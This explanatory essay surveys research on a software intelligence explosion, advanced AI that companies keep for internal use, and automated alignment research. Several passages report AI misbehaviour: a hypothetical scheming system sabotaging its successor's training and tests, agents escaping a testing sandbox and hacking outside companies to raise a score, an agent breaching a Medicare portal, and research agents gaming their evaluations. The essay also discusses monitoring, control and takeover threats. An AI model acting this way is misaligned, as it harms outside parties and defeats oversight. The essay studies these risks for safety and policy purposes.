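# What a software intelligence explosion inside AI companies would mean for safety and policy

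## The software feedback loop and the case for preparing before it starts

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI software and so make AI progress faster and faster, without additional computer chips. The idea goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore build one smarter than itself. The idea stayed speculative for decades because people did all the AI research. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a review whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

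Nobody knows whether research automation, meaning AI systems doing research and development that people used to do, will set off a software intelligence explosion. The possibility matters for policy partly because most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking chips. A company that needed no new chips could pull far ahead without being detected this way.

### Chips, software and the loop

AI developers make progress by using more computing power ("compute"), which means buying more or better chips, and by improving software. In this literature, software covers nearly everything else: the structure of a model, the method of training it, the data, and the programs around a finished model that let it use tools or work through long tasks. GPT-3 was essentially GPT-2 with far more compute. OpenAI made ChatGPT by improving software, further training an existing model to hold a conversation. The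 split between the two is hard to measure. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a simulation study from Forethought, a research organisation that works on advanced AI, assumes that each accounts for half of recent progress.

A company can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost at once, while a new generation of chips takes years of design and factory building. This makes possible a software feedback loop, in which better AI does better AI research, which produces better AI. Once AI systems do all the research, doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers find the easy improvements early and later ones take more work.

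Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson describe the contest between these forces in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their toy example, one automated researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. The doubling after that, at 18 papers, takes four researchers four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. Progress accelerates when each doubling needs less than twice the work of the one before, and slows when it needs more.

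A single number, r, captures this. It is the number of times software doubles when the cumulative research effort behind it doubles. If R is all the effort spent so far, the level of software is proportional to R^r, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. With chips fixed and research fully automated, effort per month is proportional to the level of software, which means the workforce has doubled in the meantime. Dividing the extra work by the extra workforce gives the length of each doubling relative to the last:

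2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

Suppose the first doubling of software takes 4 months. If r is 1.2, the second doubling needs about 1.8 times as much work but has twice the workforce, so it takes about 3.6 months, and the next two take 3.2 and 2.8 months. If r is 0.7, the second doubling takes about 5.4 months, and the next two take 7.2 and 9.8 months. After two years, software in the faster case has doubled about nine times, a gain of about 500-fold, while software in the slower case has completed three doublings, an eight-fold gain. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes 4 months and growth is exponential.

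A feedback loop that fades can still produce fast progress before it does. Eth and Davidson work through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes only a month. Software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with what leading systems were then gaining each year from chips and software combined, but the gains in their case start from a system that can already do all of AI research.

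Read literally, an r above 1 implies infinite progress in finite time, which no one in the debate expects. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows that this would require the time for one trip round the loop to shrink towards zero fast enough. Training runs and experiments almost certainly have some minimum length. With that minimum, growth can still outpace any exponential, but it never becomes infinite in finite time. Physical limits on what a fixed stock of chips can do would also push r below 1 eventually, though nobody knows how far those limits lie above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

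### What the evidence says about r

Researchers can estimate r from past data because people have put measurable effort into AI software for years. Eth and Davidson rely mostly on work by the research group Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, Epoch's central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for related fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. These estimates reflect efficiency gains but largely leave out new abilities, so Eth and Davidson adjust upward, to a best guess of 1 to 4.

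They then lower the estimate again, because all this history comes from a period when compute was growing fast, and some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips they used for experiments. They put r at about 0.5 to 2 with chips fixed. The threshold is inside that range, so whether r is above it depends on an adjustment they made largely by judgement.

Later estimates have not settled whether r is above 1. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho of Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for image recognition, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Only the estimate for language models has a 90% interval entirely above 1, at about 1.1 to 3.2. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at such levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would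 be ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. But Ho and Whitfill acknowledge a weakness in their data. They measured effort by counting papers in each field, which misses ideas that cross between fields, such as the work on image recognition that contributed an important part of language models' design.

The most serious objection is that AI researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill treat research output as a combination of labour and compute, and infer from company spending that compute has about two-thirds of the weight. If labour multiplies while compute stays fixed, the effective value of r falls to a third of the original estimate, and all of their estimates drop below 1.

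Economists often go further and treat the two inputs as complements, each of little use without the other. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works out one version, in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times. That limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because at 30 times the usual pace, a month would bring two and a half years of progress.

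Eth and Davidson have several replies. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for example, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Abundant automated labour could also catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it once the answer is clear. Some improvements, such as better prompting, hardly need large experiments.

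The strength of these replies depends on how large AI research experiments need to be. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), show that an explosion requires that labour can substitute for compute to a sufficient degree. Chan and colleagues add that, on the limited data available, an explosion is not possible if useful experiments must grow in step with the largest training runs. Reducing the compute each experiment needs would not help in that case, because the same efficiency gains also make the largest runs larger in effect. The objection loses most of its force if small tests remain a good guide to large systems. AI companies could find out whether they do, for instance by randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams and comparing what they discover, which is the sort of trial Ho and Whitfill want.

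Training time raises a similar difficulty. The largest runs can take three months or more, so each cycle of a feedback loop that includes one must take at least that long. Eth and Davidson expect companies to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten runs, or to improve existing models without retraining them from scratch. They conclude that retraining would more likely delay an explosion than prevent it.

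*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly estimates that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, though it appears to be strengthening. In a note for the evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), two of the researchers list reasons an acceleration might peter out, including shortages of data and of compute for experiments. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

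### The growth argument

The philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse start from this uncertainty in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the best-known argument for preparing early. They think a software feedback loop is about as likely as not to drive accelerating progress. Their main conclusion, that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, does not depend on the loop.

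Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the number of AI systems at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model at that level falls about ten-fold a year and the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. This estimate leaves out any gain from the systems becoming smarter.

This difference hardly matters while AI does little of the world's research, but the next premise is that it will come to matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that within two decades, and quite possibly within one, AI systems will be able to do almost all the thinking that research requires, and as much of it as all humans combined.

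The rest of the argument depends on how much more research effort a century of progress would take. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard economic model of how research produces ideas, which allows for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work. They calculate that total research effort would have to rise about 600-fold over the ten years, or nearly double every year.

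The paper's conservative case easily meets this requirement. It assumes that training runs have stopped growing, that no software feedback loop exists, and that gains in efficiency and in chips for running models have slowed by about 30%. AI research effort still grows five-fold a year, or about ten million-fold over a decade. (One sentence of the paper says ten billion-fold, but its table and the arithmetic both support ten million.) That is still about a thousand times more than needed if the requirement is raised to 10,000-fold to allow for slow physical experiments. With a feedback loop and room for larger training runs, growth would be 25-fold a year.

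With a margin that wide, the exact growth rates matter fairly little. The argument depends more on the premise that AI will match human researchers, which is easier to challenge. Extra copies help only if they can do the work; as Ho and Whitfill remark, infinite copies of GPT-2 would arguably have had little effect on the world. If AI can't do some necessary part of research, that part will limit overall progress, however many copies a company can run. Evidence since March 2025 has strengthened MacAskill and Moorhouse's case on this point. They relied on a trend in which the length of machine-learning tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months. Chan and colleagues report that the doubling time since 2024 has been nearer three months, and if that continues, AI will handle months-long projects by mid-2028.

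The conservative case assumes that the number of chips for running AI keeps roughly doubling each year, so it is an argument for preparing for fast technological change in general. A software feedback loop would make that change faster and start it inside a few companies rather than across the economy.

### Grand challenges, and whether they can wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. In that version, the United States drops the atomic bomb three months after launching the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. Human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. They suggest this would be like living through a century of ordinary length with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

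They call developments "grand challenges" if how they are handled strongly affects how well the future goes. One is AI systems escaping human control, and another is new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny drones. A small group could also seize power, perhaps with systems that nobody outside a company knows about, and regimes could use AI to entrench their values indefinitely. Other challenges are the moral and legal status of digital minds, the division of resources in space, and the effect of AI on a society's ability to reason together. Benefits can be grand challenges too, since a society could ignore good advice or fail to share new wealth.

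Many people who expect superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, think the only thing to work on now is alignment, the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. If alignment fails, they argue, AI takes over and no other preparation matters. If it succeeds, people can hand the remaining problems to an AI adviser far wiser than themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. Searching by hand for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But some problems will arrive before the superintelligence that could solve them. A group with moderately capable AI might seize a country or a company, and any later superintelligence would belong to that group. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to appear earlier than an AI takeover, because AI systems could take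 power more easily with help from people who already had some.

Other opportunities will close. Governments are negotiating norms on autonomous weapons now, and a new agreement on space could come around 2027; the last major one has barely changed in almost 60 years. Some measures are also slow however good the advice is. Treaties take years to negotiate, officials serve fixed terms, and whoever is in office when superintelligence arrives will rely largely on what they learned beforehand.

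Rivals also have to strike some bargains early, while neither knows who will win, because once one of them has superintelligence, it has no reason to share. Before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future power and resources to a one-in-five chance of all of it.

That last argument is clever, but I would not be the only reader to find it weaker than the others.

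It works only if the promise still binds the winner afterwards, and MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves call credible commitments very challenging. It also weakens once one side believes it is ahead. The arguments from early dangers and from slow institutions do not depend on such a promise, and they are enough to refute the claim that everything but alignment can wait. They do not show that every grand challenge deserves attention today.

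MacAskill and Moorhouse propose mostly modest preparations. Rules in the United States and Britain make it hard for civil servants who handle sensitive matters to use the strongest public models, and governments could change those rules and train their staff. Developers could decide in advance what an AI system should do if a president's order seems to conflict with the constitution. The two also propose ways of slowing the explosion and agreeing on a trigger point that would mark its start. Little would be lost by doing much of this if no explosion came, so they think it is justified even though the odds are uncertain.

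### Physical experiments and slow adoption

Research takes more than thinking, since drug trials have to wait for human bodies to respond and laboratories need equipment to be built. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that abundant AI labour would design far better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They also point out that progress is an average across fields, so fast enough progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could deliver a century's worth of advances even if medicine made none.

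The point about averages defends the headline figure but somewhat weakens the rest of the argument. Several grand challenges, including drone swarms, larger nuclear arsenals and space settlement, depend on factories and materials. They would arrive much more slowly if a decade brought astonishing progress in mathematics but only ordinary progress in manufacturing. Challenges that consist mainly of software, such as cyberattacks and mass persuasion, would not be delayed.

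Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader objection in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Adoption is limited by how fast people and organisations change their habits. The essay compares AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them, which took decades. If AI follows the same course, its effects will arrive gradually however quickly the models improve, and institutions will have time to adjust.

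This is a good reason to doubt that daily life would change as fast as the technology. It has less force against the software feedback loop, because an AI company can use its own systems without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be among the first kinds of work AI takes over, since the work is mostly digital, success is often easy to measure, and the companies know their own methods better than anyone else's.

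Slow adoption can also leave a society less safe, because defences often require more work in the physical world than attacks do. AI might speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, as Chan and colleagues note, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and give it to one patient at a time.

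## Advanced AI used inside companies and unseen by the public

A company that automated its own AI research could use the systems that did the work as soon as they finished training, without selling them. The public might see them months later or never. Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own company, whether or not it ever releases the system. The result is an internal-external gap, the difference in capability between the best system a company uses itself and the best one the public can use.

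How far the public falls behind a company's internal AI depends on how long the company waits before releasing a system and how much its AI improves in the meantime. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives this delay as an early case of a company keeping a system to itself. At the ordinary pace of progress, a six-month wait puts the public six months behind. If AI research ran ten times as fast, the same wait would put the public behind by the equivalent of five years of ordinary progress.

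Outsiders might not notice a software intelligence explosion, because better software needs no new data centres, which are hard to hide. A company could also move chips from serving customers to running automated researchers without changing how its data centres look from outside. Experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, but the workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, lists automated AI research as a potential source of "major strategic surprise". The report comes from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Even people inside the company could lose track of its progress. The *Technical primer* published by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 warns that faster progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI systems can do and to develop safeguards for them.

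AI companies already use AI heavily in their own work. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) doing research and engineering at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. These figures come from the companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collected them for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI.

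Other AI systems do most of the checking. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, or one to two in every thousand. People review about 50, so human safety reviewers see roughly one in every one to two million transcripts. This estimate covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform and leaves out whatever engineers notice while working with their own agents.

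### Why testing before release comes too late

In early 2025, most AI companies' safety policies centred on testing a model before releasing it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, explains why this approach suits powerful AI less well than it suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger their users. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can use the model even if its developer never releases it. Employees could misuse a model that the public knows nothing about, for ideological or practical reasons. An agent with aims its developers did not intend could sabotage research or copy itself to outside computers during internal use, and perhaps during training.

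Theft is the hardest of these risks to undo. A company can stop misuse by shutting off its staff's access or withdrawing the product from customers, but thieves can still steal a model that nobody is using. METR therefore wanted companies to secure their weights before developing more powerful models, to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use at the latest. It also asked for published safety policies and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

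METR granted that secrecy gives some security, since thieves are less likely to go after a model they have never heard of. But secrecy also leaves people unprepared. For example, if the public doesn't know that an image generator can produce a convincing photograph of anything, people won't know to distrust photographs, and whoever has the generator can fool them.

This problem would exist without a software intelligence explosion, but one would make it worse because a company might train and use several generations of systems between public releases. A test tied to releases would miss those generations.

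### Hidden misalignment and hidden power

METR assumed that companies would release their models eventually. Three months later, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, examined why companies might stop releasing them. Researchers are the scarcest and most valuable workers an AI company has. Using a system that can do their work would help the leading company extend its lead, while selling it would help rivals catch up. Stix and colleagues thought companies would likely keep a growing number of advanced systems for internal use only, possibly for as long as the systems were in service.

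One danger Pistillo and colleagues examine is a scheming system, meaning one that covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A company that had failed to notice the scheming might put the system to work on AI research, or even use it in place of safety researchers. The system could then tamper with its successor's training to give it the same aims, and sabotage the tests that would have revealed this. The company would put the successor to work on the next generation, and the cycle would repeat with a more capable system each time.

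This cycle is hypothetical, but there is evidence for one of its premises. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests failed to distinguish production models from models that developers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A company might well rely on a misaligned system without knowing it. This finding does not show that the system could steer its successor's training without people or other monitors noticing.

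The other danger is that if one company's AI improved very fast in secret, its leaders could gather economic and political power before any government knew there was something to check. Stix and colleagues think this could disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or abruptly. Forethought's 2025 report on AI-enabled coups explains that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did the same work could remove the need for their cooperation, especially if only a few people controlled the most capable systems.

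For this to happen, the company's lead would have to be large and stay secret long enough for someone to use it. Better software does not by itself provide weapons or factories, so an early attempt would have to rely on what software can do, such as hacking, planning and persuasion. A system that did exactly what its owners asked would serve the group better than a misaligned one, so solving alignment would not remove this danger.

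Stix and colleagues looked for precedents in industries that handle dangerous things long before selling them, including drugs, experimental aircraft and nuclear reactors. They paid most attention to pathogens and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides, because harm from these can spread quickly, widely and irreversibly. Rules in these industries commonly require developers to assess risks, share safety-critical information and limit access within their own organisations. These precedents show that oversight can begin before there is a product. They are less helpful for designing detailed rules for AI, because a laboratory usually knows which pathogen it is storing, while an AI company may not know everything its new system can do.

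The recommendations in *AI Behind Closed Doors* apply the same approach to AI companies:

- Test a system for scheming before using it internally, and put controls in place.
- Give staff different levels of access according to what they need.
- Set up a board and a separate team to supervise internal deployment.
- Tell selected staff and government agencies what a system can do, and how the company has made it safe, before internal use begins.
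- Draw up emergency plans with governments.

Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer access to energy and better security in return for this information. They addressed the recommendations to companies, which were free to ignore them. In November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues found that companies still disclosed the automation of their research only voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures.

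### What researchers expect companies to do

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers whether companies would keep their best systems to themselves. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and five came from the wider industry and from nonprofits.

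Seventeen of the 25 participants in a study by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. A second count, for which the researchers used Anthropic's Claude to sort the answers, was less one-sided. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about systems able to speed up AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected public release, and six gave a mixed answer, such as that it would vary by company. Field and colleagues do not reconcile the two counts.

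The most common reason interviewees gave for expecting secrecy was that a release would help competitors, which they mentioned in 12 interviews. They also cited the shortage of chips in 10 interviews, since a chip that serves customers cannot also run experiments. One former researcher at a leading company suggested that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. At that rate, a company would lose money by renting the chips to the public at ordinary prices.

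Money was also the main reason participants gave for expecting companies to release their systems. A startup founder said AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and do so by showing growing revenue. Others pointed out that companies lack the expertise to exploit their systems in every field and would earn more by selling access to people who have it. A few doubted that anyone could keep such a secret for long, given spies, parallel discoveries and employees who change jobs. The possibility that the government would step in came up in seven interviews, and one participant predicted an FBI raid.

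These pressures may lead companies to compromise by selling a weaker version of their AI and keeping the full version for themselves. Several participants expected this, and it would satisfy investors without closing the gap between internal and public AI.

The researchers disagreed more sharply about whether the loop would happen. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while several academics thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections fail, and sceptics said that the companies profit from exaggeration. The sample was small, and ten participants were recruited through personal contacts and recommendations, so it cannot show what most researchers believe. The participants' reasons are more useful than the counts, and events in 2026 tested some of those reasons.

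### Withheld systems in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the news led the Trump administration to act as a gatekeeper for the industry. According to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold*, Anthropic limited the model to eleven organisations so that they could use it to secure their software. OpenAI, by contrast, opened its cybersecurity model to thousands of vetted defenders.

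Withholding Mythos probably reduced risk. A general release would have given attackers the tool as soon as the people repairing the flaws had it. Anthropic also told the public what the model could do, so governments and software companies had a chance to prepare. The restriction did not remove the dangers METR had described, since someone could still have tried to steal the model and Anthropic's own staff could have misused it.

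It did not last long either: on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The release fits the view that competition and the need for revenue push companies to release their models. It also fits the compromise that Field and colleagues' participants predicted, because the public got a more restricted product than the selected organisations did.

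Mathematical results raise few concerns about danger, but they show how outsiders learn what internal systems can do. In September, OpenAI announced a machine-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. Pistillo and colleagues report that about 10,000 coordinated agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens, the fragments of words that language models write. They estimate that one person reading full-time would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read them all. When OpenAI announced further results from an unreleased model in October, Weinberg wrote in *AI's Simmering Question* that the leading AI companies could feel a new age of discovery and automation, but his readers might not.

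Secrecy made no one safer in these cases, and it was brief because companies like to announce their successes. But the public learned of the abilities only when OpenAI chose to reveal them, and a company has much less reason to publicise an internal system that is good at something alarming.

In cryptography, companies have published some findings and withheld others. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on an internal Claude model's findings about lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had also found other weaknesses, which they reported to the US government. In a joint statement on 5 December, they said they had restricted access to those findings. This secrecy is probably justified for now, because publishing a weakness before anyone can repair it would help attackers. But it protects people only if those who must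 repair the weakness know about it.

On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents did this on their own to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause model training.

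OpenAI had not released the agents, but that did not protect the two companies. This supports METR's claim that a system can harm the public before its release. METR also advises testing systems earlier, but these agents escaped while being tested for dangerous abilities, so earlier testing is an improvement only if the testing environment can contain the system.

Pistillo and colleagues trace a series of such incidents in 2026 to internal deployment, across all the leading AI companies. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, its monitors flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run.

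The public sometimes waited far longer to find out. Information Age reported in November 2026 that an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. In this case, secrecy kept people from learning about a risk that affected them. Outside evaluators might reveal such cases sooner, but Linford cites an October Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought control over what their evaluators publish. Companies have good reason to withhold the technical details of an attack, but not the fact that it took place, which the victims need to know to check their own systems.

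## Less time for alignment work, and ways to gain time

Finding out why an AI system misbehaved can take months, even if developers can shut it down within hours. If developers replaced their systems faster, researchers would have less time to understand each one before its successor arrived.

Suppose a company produces a new generation of models every 12 months, and a safety study of the current generation takes six. The researchers finish six months before the next generation appears, so the company can use their findings in it. If development runs four times faster, a new generation appears every three months, and the study ends just as the second successor to the generation it examined appears.

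AI could speed up the study too. But suppose it can't speed up a fifth of the work, because people have to judge the results or watch how a system behaves over time. The study then takes at least 1.2 months, however fast the rest becomes. That leaves time to finish before the next generation if generations come every three months, but not if development runs 12 times faster and they come every month.

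Even at four times the pace, the researchers would have to complete the study in a month and a half to finish halfway through a generation, as they did originally. Part of the study can't be hurried, so they would have to do the rest 16 times faster.

Computer scientists call this kind of limit Amdahl's law. The parts of a process that nobody can speed up determine how fast the whole can go. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers now produce so much code with AI that human review has become a bottleneck.

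Forethought notes that training runs and large experiments slow development too. If companies couldn't shorten them, new generations of models would not arrive every month. These delays give safety researchers time. But a company has to train a model before using it, while nothing forces it to wait for a safety study, so it may skip slow steps in safety research.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated how fast development might become in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). Their model starts when AI can do all of AI research. They ran it many times, varying how much this speeds up software progress at first, how quickly returns diminish, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They defined a year of progress as what chips and software together delivered in a year at recent rates. They put the chance of more than three years of progress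 in under a year at about 60%, and the chance of more than ten years at about 20%.

In the worked example, three years of progress in one year would bring a new generation every four months, which leaves time for a study sped up with AI's help. Ten years of progress in one year would bring a new generation every 1.2 months, which is exactly the shortest time the study can take. Davidson and Houlden had to choose many of their inputs by judgement, so the probabilities are rough.

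The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecast is based largely on METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress.

### Using AI to do the alignment research

Many people at AI companies hope that automated researchers will do alignment work in addition to building better models. According to Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, alignment has more promising ideas than people to try them. A company could try more of these ideas by running thousands of automated researchers at once.

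Wen and colleagues tested this on a problem that resembles supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors. A weak model teaches a stronger one by labelling examples, some of them incorrectly. The aim is for the strong model to learn the intended task without copying its teacher's mistakes. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

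Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods on a task that involved judging chatbot answers, and scored 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, 800 hours in total, and scored 0.97. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared findings on a forum. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per hour of agent work.

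The agents did better when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. Without these suggestions they soon settled on similar ideas, though they still scored almost three times as high as the two human researchers. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, who had far more working hours and were free to invent new methods, but it still shows that a company can buy a lot of this kind of research cheaply.

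The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, and the second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the strong model worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried just one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's systems for training commercial models. The result improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they applied the method badly, but they also found that the agents tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they had been given.

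In a follow-up, Anthropic got better results on a large model. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix alignment failures in an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap between that version's score on alignment tests and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72%.

This is the stronger evidence that automated alignment research could help in practice, because a weaker model improved a stronger one of commercial size. It gives less support to the idea that AI can discover new alignment methods, since in related experiments on ten kinds of failure, the agents mostly refined published ones. For example, 98% of their proposals for reducing sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users, used one known technique. Anthropic also did not test whether the improvements would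 persist through extensive further training on other tasks.

### Checking and trusting automated researchers

Both experiments used problems with a score, which most alignment problems don't have. Anthropic warns that automated researchers could eventually produce an "alien science" of results that people cannot verify. It responds that people can still follow what the agents do, and that better methods for weak models to supervise strong ones might help train agents to judge vaguer questions. But finding those methods is the problem the agents were working on. Until it is solved, people would have to spend more of their time designing tests, as Wen and colleagues expect, and that work may be hard to speed up.

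Those tests are difficult to design because the agents looked for ways around them. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Another agent was supposed to predict whether code was correct, but realised it could run the code and read off the result. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries, but a subtle error in an unfamiliar theory would be much harder to catch.

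The AI doing the research may also be misaligned, in which case it could sabotage alignment work just as a scheming system could tamper with its successor's training. Anthropic acknowledges that the rare failures in today's models could compound as models build their successors. In an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), David Krueger, an AI researcher who runs the nonprofit Evitable, called it "insane" to hand control of this process to a system that isn't clearly aligned.

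Companies might not have to trust an automated researcher if they could monitor it. In the follow-up experiments, Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 transcripts of the agents' work, and it found cheating attempts in 39. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating, because the agents still tend to reveal it in their written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. People can also rerun an experiment when they suspect an inflated score, but they have no similar way to check whether an agent is quietly avoiding the most useful ideas.

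A third difficulty is that companies may prefer to use their computing power for other things. The $18,000 experiment used small models, but alignment research on the largest ones competes for computing power with building better models and serving customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how a regulator might divide a company's chips among these uses.

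In Gan's main case, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same policy cuts it to 14%. The best alternative Gan tested, which also takes computing power from capability research, lowers the risk by less than one more percentage point.

These percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. They suggest that a company could become much safer without delaying its next AI model, which makes the case for slowing down less obvious. But a company that served its customers less would lose revenue to its rivals, so it might not do this unless a regulator required every company to. More computing power also cannot speed up the parts of a safety study that need human judgement or long observation, and only slower development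 leaves more time for those.

### Three ways to slow an explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in their paper for Forethought, suggest that a leading country or alliance could build a large enough lead to slow down safely during the period of fastest change. Its rivals might accept that lead if they believed a promise to share power afterwards. But building the lead requires moving fast first, which could provoke the race that the lead is meant to make unnecessary.

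Regulation could slow development as a side effect. Governments might require companies to test systems for alignment and dangerous abilities before release, or give welfare protections to AI systems with a reasonable claim to moral status. These rules could be worth having anyway. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think they would probably need international agreement, because otherwise countries without them would gain an advantage. Tests before release would also do little about systems that a company uses only internally.

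The most surprising suggestion for gaining time is to start the explosion earlier. A fixed stock of chips can do only so much, however good the software, so if people make some of the possible software improvements now, fewer remain for automated researchers to make in a sudden burst. The explosion would then be more spread out, with lower peak speeds and more time to use good AI advice.

This makes sense if the limits are close, but MacAskill and Moorhouse think they are very far away. By their figures, better algorithms make training about three times more efficient each year, while a software feedback loop might bring a further million-fold gain. An extra year of ordinary progress now would use up only about a twelfth of the doublings in that gain, and it would bring dangerous systems closer before alignment researchers were ready for them. The benefit looks small for the risk, at least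 while alignment research lags behind.

### Pacing the frontier

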